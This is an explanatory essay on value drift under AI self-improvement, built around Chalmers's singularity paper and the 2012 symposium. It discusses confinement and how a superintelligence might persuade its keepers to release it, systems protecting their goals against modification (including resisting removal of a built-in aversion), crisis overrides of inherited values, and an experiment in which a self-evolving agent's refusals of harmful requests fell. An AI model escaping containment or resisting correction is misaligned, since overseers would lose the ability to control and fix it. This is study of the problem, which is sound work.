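# Value drift under self-improvement as an objection to Chalmers's plan for giving AI good values

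## Chalmers's proposal to build good values into AI

Value drift is the change or loss of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's original values over successive rounds of self-improvement, whether the system changes itself or builds a more intelligent successor. The philosopher David Chalmers raised the problem, before it had that name, as a difficulty for his own plan. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) proposed that people build good values into the first machines more intelligent than themselves, expecting those machines to pass the values on to whatever they create.

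### The intelligence explosion

The singularity of the title is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far-above-human intelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will also surpass them at designing machines.

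Chalmers restates the argument using labels for three levels of intelligence. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others.

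The last step works by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the margin by which it exceeds its creator in intelligence. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the assumption most open to attack. If it holds, AI₁ can design an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, AI₂ can design an AI₃, and enough such steps add up to AI++. People then design only the start of the chain, and any influence they have on the AI++ must pass through every system in between.

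### Internal and external constraints

Chalmers asks which limits on the design of AI and AI+ would make a good outcome from an intelligence explosion more likely. He leaves open whether the explosion would be good or bad. It could end disease and poverty, but it could also destroy all sentient life. He warns that financial, intellectual and military competition may push developers to ignore such limits. An internal constraint is a limit in an AI's own design, such as the values its makers give it. External constraints limit the relation between an AI and humans. The chief external constraint is confinement, in which people run the early systems inside a simulated world and study them there before giving them any access to ours.

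Chalmers thinks that confinement would help with early AI and AI+ but would almost certainly fail against AI++. A simulated world is useful to people only if they can at least observe it, and anything they observe is information that has leaked out. An AI++ that could talk to its keepers could work out what to say to make them release it. If it had access to human texts, it might learn enough psychology to get out without talking to them. If he is right, only internal constraints remain for AI++.

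One internal constraint is to build an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own, which would avoid the question of values. Chalmers grants that such a system, under a responsible controller, seems less risky than an autonomous one and might be a useful first step. He doubts that it is feasible, because the best way to achieve high intelligence may be to build general intelligence. Even if it is feasible, the system's abilities would be limited, and so would any intelligence explosion that involved it. His main objection is that the arrangement is unstable in the long run. Someone will eventually produce AIs with humanlike cognitive capacities, if only by copying a brain, and once someone enhances those AIs, people will have to deal with autonomous systems anyway.

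### How values pass down the generations

From this point Chalmers assumes that AI systems have goals, desires and preferences, and he calls all of these values. He admits that this may be a kind of anthropomorphism, since an AI++ could be so foreign that the description is useless, but he thinks it is a reasonable working assumption.

The plan then rests on Chalmers's cautious claim that the values of AI and AI+ systems "may well constrain" the values of the systems they create, and so those of an eventual AI++. He adds that what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what the AI++ values. In his example, people who value scientific progress have reason to create AI and AI+ systems that value it too. It will be natural for those systems to create successors that also value it, and because the successors will be so capable, the outcome should include a great deal of science.

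Chalmers says little about why systems would naturally pass their values on to their successors. Earlier work that he cites, some of it by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, gives fuller reasoning. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether people can be sure that these systems will behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. In a talk the following year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued briefly that systems will tend to keep their goals. A change that a system makes to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. The system evaluates the change by its current goals, and a future in which it pursues something else is usually bad by that standard. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books has strong reason to avoid a modification that would make it want to burn them. The same reasoning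 applies to a separate successor, which is also a means to its creator's current goals.

Omohundro allows for some odd exceptions, one of which he credits to Carl Shulman, who later contributed to the debate on Chalmers's paper. A system in conflict with others might gain by acquiring a real preference for retaliating even when this harms the system itself, and by letting its rivals see that preference, because its threats would then be credible. Apart from such cases, the argument shows only that a self-improving system has a motive to preserve its values.

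Chalmers gives most credit to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a book-length web document from the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says that it covers most of these issues in much more depth than he does. Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however advanced the systems become. His argument that goals will remain stable is similar to Omohundro's. A Friendly AI expects its actions to follow from its goals, so it expects unfriendly goals to lead to unfriendly events, which are undesirable according to its present goals.

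But Yudkowsky also draws a lesson for designers that goes beyond Chalmers's proposal. "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI," he writes, because a system with full access to its own code can remove any rule it does not regard as justified. A feature lasts through repeated self-modification only if the system's current goals give it a reason to keep that feature. He therefore considers putting the right values into the first system a smaller part of the job than designing the structure that holds them, and wants an AI that seeks to learn what friendliness requires and can correct its programmers' mistakes.

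### Human-based and non-human-based AI

How much work the designers have to do depends on where AI+ comes from. Human-based AI may be an emulation, which simulates a human brain closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, or an enhanced living brain. Non-human-based AI has a design of its own.

Human-based systems are likely to share the basic values of their human sources, but their other values may differ. An emulation that cares about its own survival, like its source, may therefore care more about emulations in general than ordinary people do. The differences will grow if designers make many emulations of one person or adjust an emulation's values afterwards. Human-based systems would also inherit human failings, since people want some things that on reflection they would prefer not to want, but these failings are at least familiar. Chalmers concludes that there is much to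 be said for human-based AI from the standpoint of human self-interest. He is less sure of its moral value, because a new species might be objectively better than an enhanced version of the existing one. His closing list of maxims recommends human-based AI "if possible" and human-friendly values otherwise.

AI may well not be human-based, since research on other kinds of AI could succeed sooner and Chalmers thinks it unrealistic to deter that research. He also describes limits to the human-based route. Emulation alone does not lead to AI+, because emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Enhancement that keeps a biological core is probably at best a first stage of an intelligence explosion, because brains are slow and their architecture may limit what they can do. So it seems that even systems that begin with human values would eventually have to rebuild themselves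 thoroughly or design something unlike themselves. They would then face the problem that human designers of non-human AI face from the outset.

### Which values, and how to instil them

For non-human-based AI, Chalmers would start by making the AI value human survival and well-being and obedience to human commands. He calls these maxims Asimovian, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots have built-in laws requiring them to protect and obey people. He would also have the AI value much of what people value, such as scientific progress, peace and justice.

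An AI could share such values in two ways. It might value the fulfilment of human values, whatever those happen to be. The danger is that an AI++ could fulfil those values by changing them, for example by making people want only what they already have. Alternatively, the AI might directly value the same things that people value, such as peace or scientific progress. People and machines could then end up competing for those things. Chalmers says that either approach needs great care and does not choose between them.

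The writer Pamela McCorduck doubted that human values could serve as a template. She thought they were too varied for simple schemes of internal constraint, as Awret (2012) reports in his *Introduction* to a symposium on Chalmers's paper. Her doubt applies to both approaches, since a designer who lists values must decide whose to include, and an AI that aims to fulfil human values must decide what to do when people disagree.

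Suppose that the designers have settled on the values. How they put them in depends on how they make the AI. If they write its program directly, they may be able to write the values in as well. The clearest case is an AI that follows decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice. Such a system needs a utility function U, which assigns to every possible outcome a real number that measures how desirable the outcome is. For each available action *a*, the system calculates the expected utility

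EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

that is, it multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Whoever sets U controls what the system aims at.

A small mistake in defining an AI's utility function, U, can have large effects. Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If U measures the number in the register, the robot does best by raising that number directly instead of playing chess. It would gain nothing by tampering with the register if U measured the games it actually won.

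Chalmers doubts, however, that people will reach AI by direct programming, the route that would give designers the most control over its values. He also considers other routes, including machine learning and artificial evolution. In these, designers choose the system's initial state and the algorithm that changes it, and they influence the process along the way, but they do not fix the final state. They can reward certain actions during learning, or select for them in artificial evolution, which produces variations on a population of AIs and keeps the successful ones. Either method produces a system disposed to act as they wanted, but Chalmers claims only that this gives them "at least some control" over its values. He finds evolution particularly worrying, because systems that have evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species.

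### The symposium of 2012

Chalmers presented the paper as a plenary talk at a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, where he and Uziel Awret agreed that it would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret edited the edition. The journal printed 26 contributions in two issues in 2012 and then a response from Chalmers. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and two writers.

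Only three of the responses to Chalmers's article on the singularity are mainly about how to make an intelligence explosion go well. They are by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Roman Yampolskiy and the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers gives each of the three a single paragraph. He counts about twelve articles on whether there will be a singularity, or AI at all, and several more on consciousness and personal identity. He remarks that most articles on how to get a good outcome, and on what a singularity would be like, do not engage with his own in much depth. He finds this appropriate because his article "had the least to say" in these areas.

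*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposes an external constraint, a protocol for confining an AI more securely. Goertzel's plan for a guardian AI and Hanson's case for relying on law bear more directly on what happens to an AI's values. So do two articles that Chalmers puts under other headings, Jürgen Schmidhuber's on machines that rewrite themselves and Murray Shanahan's on how superintelligent minds might differ from human ones.

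## How the values could be lost between AI+ and AI++

Chalmers raises this objection to his own plan right after he explains how designers might put values into an AI. Even if they succeed and the first AI or AI+ has values that people approve of, he writes, there is no guarantee that those values will last all the way to AI++. He says this also applies to human-based systems. Designers can try to make each system value creating successors that share its values, but that leaves "room for many things to go wrong", two of which he describes briefly.

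The values could be lost if another value overrides the system's wish to pass them on. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. The system may knowingly risk giving the successor the wrong values because it cares more about saving the world.

The values could also be lost by accident. Even if every system in the chain tries to preserve them, creating or enhancing a system can have unforeseen consequences. Chalmers gives no example, but an enhancement might change a system's concepts, so that a goal its designers stated in terms of "human well-being" comes to cover something they never had in mind.

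A stronger wish to preserve values would make overrides rarer, but it would not prevent accidents, which happen despite the wish. Chalmers also considers a third route, in which a more intelligent system rejects its inherited values as irrational. This depends on whether reason favours some values over others.

### Why neutral values are dangerous

Chalmers expects disaster, by human standards, if a powerful AI+ or AI++ has the wrong values at any point in the chain. He says that humans cannot expect to survive in the long run even alongside a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. If a system values human existence only because it values all conscious or intelligent life, their chances of survival are at best unclear.

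Chalmers also used scientific progress as his example of how inheritance should work. Together, the two examples suggest how a chain of AI systems could fail even though most of the values are passed on. If human survival drops off the designers' list of values along the way, the AI++ will still pursue everything else on it.

Chalmers does not explain why neutrality is so dangerous, but Omohundro gives a reason in his talk. More space, time, matter and free energy make almost any goal easier to reach, so AI systems will try to acquire them and will not automatically avoid hurting others. People depend on the same resources, and a system that is neutral about human existence could take those resources without aiming to kill anyone. Hanson disagrees with Chalmers and thinks it matters more that AI systems obey the law than that they share human values.

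### How the risk builds up over many steps

If losing the values at any step leads to disaster, even a small risk per step could matter. The figures that follow are an illustration and not Chalmers's own, since he puts no number on the risk. Let *r*ₖ be the probability that step *k* destroys the values. The probability that they survive *n* steps is then

S(*n*) = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) ⋯ (1 − *r*ₙ).

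If each step carries a constant 1% risk of losing the values, they have about a 90% chance of surviving 10 steps and about a 37% chance of surviving 100. If the risk starts at 1% and halves at each step, they have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of steps. The table also includes an intermediate case, where the risk at step *k* is 1% divided by *k*.

| Risk at step *k* | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
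|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% divided by *k* | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 1%, halving at each step | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When the risks are small, S(*n*) is close to e^(−*R*), where *R* is the sum of the risks up to step *n*. The halving risks never add up to more than 2%. The constant risks add up to 100% after 100 steps. In the intermediate case the sum has no upper limit, so an endless chain would eventually lose the values. But the sum grows so slowly that S(*n*) falls only slightly over 1,000 steps.

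The number of generations between AI+ and AI++ depends on how much each improves on the last. Chalmers considers a case in which AI++ requires a 100-fold increase in some capacity. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, that takes 49 generations, and with a constant 1% risk of losing the values in each generation, they have a 61% chance of surviving. If each generation doubles the capacity, seven generations are enough and the chance is 93%. But doubling a capacity is a much bigger change than improving it by a tenth, so it may well carry a larger risk.

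These calculations assume that failures are independent and that lost values are never regained, and both assumptions greatly affect the results. If all the systems pass on values by the same method, and that method has a 1% chance of being faulty but otherwise never fails, the values survive any number of steps with a probability of at least 99%. If failures are independent, with a 1% chance of losing the values at each step, but a chain that has lost them has a 10% chance of regaining them at each step, the probability that the values are intact levels off at about 91%. On Chalmers's view, though, even a temporary loss could be disastrous. The calculations also treat the values as either wholly kept or wholly lost, but a chain might lose them gradually.

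The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the risk falls fast enough as the systems become more intelligent. A more intelligent designer should make fewer mistakes, but each designer has to predict the behaviour of a successor more intelligent than itself. If the difficulty of that prediction depends mainly on the ratio of the successor's intelligence to its designer's, and that ratio stays the same from one generation to the next, there is no obvious reason for the risk to fall.

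Elsewhere in the 2010 paper, Chalmers warns that intelligence may go together with some capacities, such as calculation, better than with others, such as wisdom. He does not apply this to the capacity to preserve values, but the same doubt seems to arise there. Systems could become much better at designing successors but only slightly better at checking what those successors value.

### Would the systems protect their own values?

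The best reason to expect the risk to fall is the goal-preservation argument that a system has a motive to refuse changes to its present goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) concludes that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In his talk, he adds that he expects systems to study themselves in detail before they modify anything. If he is right, every system in the chain will work to reduce the risk, and the more intelligent ones should be better at it.

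This argument gives little assurance against overrides. A system can usually best achieve its goals by passing them on to its successor, but this may not be true in a crisis. Suppose the world has a 20% chance of surviving without a new successor. A hastily built one would certainly end the crisis, but it has only a 60% chance of having the right values, and the wrong values would be as bad as the world not surviving. A system that maximises expected utility according to its present goals will build the successor and accept a 40% chance of disaster.

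*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a paper on Omohundro's website, allows for cases like this. It says that a system may agree to change its goals if it is convinced that the alternative, such as a shutdown, would very likely serve its current goals worse. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A system that has lost a war might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones rather than be completely destroyed. Both examples involve pressure from others, so overrides may be more common where many AI systems compete than where one has no rivals.

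The argument implies that a system will want to avoid changing its goals by accident, but not that it will be able to. It may fail to notice that a change to itself will alter them. Omohundro also mentions that a system might deliberately delete parts of its utility function that it does not expect to use, if the function takes up a lot of storage. He thinks this is unlikely, but a system with a long and detailed list of human values could misjudge which parts it would need and delete some of them.

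A formal version of the argument shows how much ability the agent needs. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that an agent will keep its goals if it anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates them by its current utility function. Their agent is perfectly rational, meaning it knows its environment perfectly and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens when the agent is slightly less than perfect.

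Their agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step. It gains between 0 and 1 units of utility per step, and it discounts the future by a factor γ, which is less than 1, so that a unit of utility *t* steps from now counts for only γᵗ today. Its choices can fall short of the best available by a small amount ε. In the worst case, the future utility that it has lost through self-modification by step *t* is

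min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

This loss grows exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), all the utility the agent could have obtained. This happens because harm in the distant future counts for very little today, so an agent that tolerates small errors may accept a modification that ruins its later behaviour. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, for example, the worst-case loss starts at a thousandth of the maximum and reaches the maximum by step 67.

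Errors in the agent's knowledge have a milder effect. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε, the loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), however long the agent runs. With the same figures, that limit is 2% of the maximum. Such an agent never accepts a change that scores worse on its nearly correct utility function.

Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would do as badly as their worst case. They assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside, and the loss grows more slowly the less the agent discounts the future. But they also assume, in the agent's favor, that it has perfect control over its modifications. This leaves out the accidents that worry Chalmers, in which an enhancement does something its designer did not foresee. So an agent with a reason to preserve its goals could lose them through slightly poor choices, even if every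 modification worked as planned.

The goal-preservation argument also depends on a system having definite goals that it can check changes against. Omohundro accepts that the first systems' goals may be only implicit in an algorithm. He expects these systems to make their goals explicit, because their later versions will also modify themselves and will need a clear statement of what to preserve. He also thinks inconsistent preferences leave a system worse off. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste its resources travelling in circles, and others could exploit it.

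Making goals explicit, however, may change them. Omohundro gives the example of a robot that is supposed to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each. If its existing goals do not settle the question, the robot cannot use them to determine which utility function would preserve them. This difficulty is likely to be greatest for systems produced by machine learning or artificial evolution, whose goals no designer wrote down. It would then arise at the start of the chain, before the system had a clear utility function to protect.

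A system whose values have drifted would resist attempts to restore the original ones if it preserves its goals in the way *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* describes. In that paper's example, a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Chalmers describes an extreme case of lasting harmful values, which he calls a "singularity bomb". This is an AI+ designed to value destroying the planet above all, and to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one of them succeeds.

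### Experiments with current AI systems

Researchers have begun to test what happens when language-model agents modify themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and store strategies from its own attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this process and 54.4% when it could consult the stored strategies. Nobody had tried to make it less safe, so the result resembles an accident in Chalmers's sense. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

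Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, found values to be more stable when he had six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, and they persisted even in a run of more than 100 rewrites. But Stroganov measured what the models wrote about their values, not how they behaved.

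Both experiments differ greatly from AI+ designing AI++. The agents changed only their stored strategies or instructions, not the underlying models, and none designed a more intelligent successor. A drop in refusals is also a change in behaviour, which does not by itself show that the agent's goals have changed.

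## Proof, delay and the AI Nanny

Chalmers considers several ways to lower the risk that an AI's values will not last until AI++. The most ambitious is to prove in advance that they will. He takes the idea from Yudkowsky and other proponents of the singularity, who want provably friendly AI, meaning AI that people can prove will always have certain benign values, as will any system it creates, and so on down the chain. Such a proof would rule out overrides as well as accidents. Chalmers calls this "a sort of ideal that we might aim for", but thinks it optimistic to expect that people will first reach AI or AI++ by such a heavily constrained route.

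### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful according to its utility function. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its utility function and all of its initial code. One part of that code, the proof searcher, tests programs that output proofs until one of them proves that a rewrite is useful.

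If the axioms are correct, requiring proof should prevent many accidents, because the machine changes nothing until it has proved that the change will help. The requirement does not prevent overrides, because proving that a change is useful does not prove that the machine's values will survive it. In a crisis, for example, a hastily built successor might provably be the machine's best option.

In the symposium, Schmidhuber argued that AI research is close to an intelligence explosion and that Gödel machines are well on the way to one. Chalmers replied that he lacked the expertise to assess this fully, but that the large gap between theory and implementation gave him pause. He wanted to see evidence that an implementation capable of starting an explosion would be practical within the next century. He was discussing whether Gödel machines would lead to an explosion, not whether they would keep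 their values. But his reply implies that they may do little to prevent value drift, since their proofs offer no protection if people reach AI+ by another route.

### The Löb obstacle

Proof also faces a difficulty in principle. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an AI that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose an AI, A₁, reasons in a formal system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and acts only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building A₂, a more intelligent AI with the same goal, formal system and rule for acting.

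1. Before it builds A₂, A₁ must prove that A₂'s actions will achieve the goal.
2. A₁ cannot do this by working out every action in advance, because it cannot fully predict a more intelligent system. It has to reason from A₂'s general properties.
3. A₁ knows that A₂ will take an action only if A₂ has proved in T that the action will achieve the goal.
4. To conclude that the action really will achieve the goal, A₁ needs a general principle: if T proves a statement φ, then φ is true.
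5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for a particular φ only if it can already prove φ itself.

A₁ therefore gets stuck at the fourth step. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove the principle for a statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. If T could prove the principle for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

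Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's better-known second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Now add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding the assumption that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T itself proves φ.

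A₁ can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system add to the previous one the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An AI that reasons in T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can trust one that reasons in T₉₈, and so on. The successors may be faster or know more, but each can prove less than the one before it, and the hundredth reasons in T₀.

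The obstacle does not itself change an AI's values. But an AI that requires proof may have to stop improving or accept weaker successors, and one that goes ahead without proof loses the guarantee. A Gödel machine would face the same problem when deciding whether to replace its proof searcher. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver points out that a self-modifying agent would want to know that its reasoning will be correct after the change, but it cannot confirm that even its present reasoning is correct.

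### What later work has repaired

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial ways around the obstacle. As Weaver describes them, each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver offers another solution, which uses a nonstandard logic. He also describes an easier case, in which the successor may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite, and so how freely it can improve itself.

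Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used this to sketch proofs that certain agents have no reason to modify themselves. These agents maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

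In the simplest case, the agent chooses a complete policy π, which specifies an action for every possible observation. If π includes self-modifications, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without them. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. The two policies then have the same expected utility,

E(*u* | π) = E(*u* | eff(π)),

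so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The authors find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles all its future choices in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self that it cannot predict. An agent that makes each choice as it arises is more realistic, but their first theorem about such agents assumes that separate choices never trap the agent in a worse overall policy. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and go on to try others that require the agent to reason about its later decisions.

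Those later results are also sensitive to error. A set of research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines an agent that cannot predict its own future choices perfectly. An error of size ε in these predictions weakens the guarantee by the same amount, so the agent might still prefer a self-modification by up to ε. That may matter over a long chain of self-modifications, since Tětek and colleagues found that small errors in an agent's choices can lead to losses that grow exponentially.

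*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) identifies a limit separate from Löb's theorem. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a program known to have a certain safety property will still have it after its next self-modification. The paper concludes that unrestricted self-modification is incompatible with lasting safety that an algorithm can verify. But a careful AI could do without an algorithm that works in every case by making only changes it can prove safe, though it might then have to pass up many useful ones.

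Later work has thus overcome the obstacle for some idealised agents, but not for the systems that people now build. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it is still an open question how guarantees can last when improvement methods based on language models are revised many times. Even a proof would cover only the goal as the designers wrote it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's goals never change, but it does worse on the real objective because the measure it improves is different.

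### Leaving the problem to the first AI+

Chalmers writes that even without a proof, people should do their best to give the first generation of AI+ good values and then leave it to those systems to work out how to perpetuate them. Delegating the problem this way could reduce accidents, because AI+ systems should be better designers than people are. It would do less to prevent overrides, since the AI+ would decide for itself when something else matters more. People would also still have to get the first generation's values right themselves.

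Elsewhere in the 2010 paper, Chalmers makes a point that supports delegation, although he does not apply it here. He allows that the ability to design intelligent systems may not go together with other traits, such as happiness. But he finds it more plausible that this ability goes together with the ability to create systems that have those traits. By the same reasoning, better designers should be better at creating systems with the values they want.

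His argument about an intelligence explosion, however, works as long as the second ability becomes very high once design ability has increased enough. Preserving values requires more, because the values must also survive the early generations, before the systems can reliably pass them on.

### A cautious intelligence explosion

Chalmers also suggests slowing the process down. In his "cautious intelligence explosion", the first AI and AI+ systems strongly disvalue creating further systems, so people can study them carefully before deciding whether to create related systems that will build more intelligent ones. The next generation might start out with the same aversion. Chalmers says this is very far from foolproof but might make a good outcome more likely.

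The delay would help mainly with accidents, because people could notice a change in a system's values before its successors inherit it. But the aversion to building successors is itself a value, so it could also drift or be overridden in a crisis. Designers would have to define it broadly enough to cover a system rewriting its own code. They would also need a way to proceed once satisfied. If systems protect their goals, as Omohundro expects, they may resist having the aversion removed, and people might have to build the next system themselves.

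Each generation would also be harder to study than the last. People might understand the first AI+ fairly well, but a much more intelligent system could work out what they want to see and behave accordingly. Chalmers claims only that the method would give people some control over "at least the early stages".

### Would AI systems choose to wait?

Designers may not need to build in this aversion if AI systems have their own reasons to avoid self-improvement. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many will have such reasons. People fear more capable AI because it may have different goals, power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and it is hard to give an AI the right goals. Salib argues that these reasons apply equally to an AI considering a more capable successor.

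Copying the AI's goal into the successor may not solve the problem. In Salib's example, an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it produces itself. If it gives a more capable successor a copy of that goal, the successor gets credit only for its own paper clips and has reason to eliminate the original as a competitor. The two could share a single goal, but Salib thinks self-improving AIs would still face most of the difficulties people face.

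An AI's decision whether to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to give an improved AI the right goals. It may improve itself if it can do so before it sees the danger, but it has reason to wait if it sees the danger and cannot yet control its successor's goals. Salib thinks the second case is much more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger, whereas people still find alignment difficult. He predicts that progress will pause at about human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

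Chalmers had allowed for this in 2010. He uses the term "motivational defeater" for a lack of will, in humans or machines, that prevents the creation of more intelligent systems. He thinks this is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. One of his examples is an AI+ intelligent enough to realise that creating successors is not in its interests.

If Salib is right, self-improving AIs have a strong incentive to avoid accidental value drift. But the incentive applies to bad values as well as good ones, and it would not stop a system from taking the risk in a crisis. It also gives them no reason to avoid safer improvements, such as running the same program on more processors. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, disagrees with Salib and argues that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because greater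 intelligence helps with almost any goal.

Competition could also push AIs to improve themselves even if each would rather wait. Salib replies that AIs may be able to cooperate more easily than people can. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a result that supports this. A program called FairBot cooperates with another program if it can prove, from that program's code, that the other will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two copies of FairBot cooperate, even where classical game theory predicts that they will not. But each program must be able to read the other's code, which rival developers might not allow.

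### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel proposes that people build one AI to hold back all the others, so that delay does not depend on every system's being willing to wait. His symposium article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presents this as a way one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about. The "AI Nanny" would be mildly superhuman, have powers of surveillance, and either prevent a singularity permanently or delay it until people know how to bring about a good one.

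Goertzel's magazine article *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) gives a fuller sketch of a temporary Nanny. It might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would control a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. It would also have to prevent technologies that threatened its work, help to end disease and scarcity, and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose.

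Goertzel rejects the suggestion that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that improves itself radically while keeping its friendly goals. He says that keeping goals through radical self-modification raises "very thorny" philosophical and technical problems, and that creating something far more intelligent than oneself involves almost surely irreducible uncertainty. He sees building the Nanny as a very difficult but more ordinary problem of science and engineering.

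The Nanny would reduce the risk of value drift by taking few of the steps that cause it. But it is inhibited only from changing its intelligence rapidly, so slow changes could still add up over 200 years. Its goals could also conflict. If a rival AI were about to overtake it, the Nanny might have to increase its own intelligence quickly to stop the rival. Chalmers expects overrides in this kind of crisis.

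Goertzel acknowledges that the Nanny might also come to interpret its goals in ways its designers did not intend. He would have it stay open to people's suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals, but he admits that it could misinterpret this instruction too. The handover would also bring back the original problem, because the Nanny's more intelligent successor would need good values. People would have had up to 200 years to work on that problem but might not have solved it.

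According to a LessWrong entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building Friendly AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that a Nanny would be much easier to build. An AI that controls the world needs good values from the start, and its designers would have to define what counts as a threat and what people would oppose. But a Nanny that hardly changes would not need a guarantee that its values will survive many rounds of radical self-improvement, and Goertzel considers providing that guarantee the hardest part.

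### The problem of competition

Chalmers also argues that even if people can build a Nanny, it will be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time a Nanny exists at level *n*, an ordinary AI will probably exist at level *n* + 1, and the Nanny will be obsolete. For example, if a Nanny takes four years longer to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, and ordinary AI advances one level every two years, the Nanny will start two levels behind.

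Chalmers accepts that a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but he doubts that such coordination is feasible. A single rogue project that succeeded before the Nanny was ready could make things worse than if nobody had tried to build a Nanny. He still thinks the idea deserves serious consideration.

Goertzel compares the Nanny to a highly intelligent person who supervises a room full of chimpanzees and would notice if they were making something dangerous. This addresses the worry that people might build a rival once the Nanny is in control, but Chalmers is concerned with rivals that exist before then. A better reply might be that advantages other than intelligence also count. A Nanny with worldwide surveillance and many robots might be able to contain a somewhat more intelligent system that had neither, but it would need those powers before the rival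 acquired any of its own.

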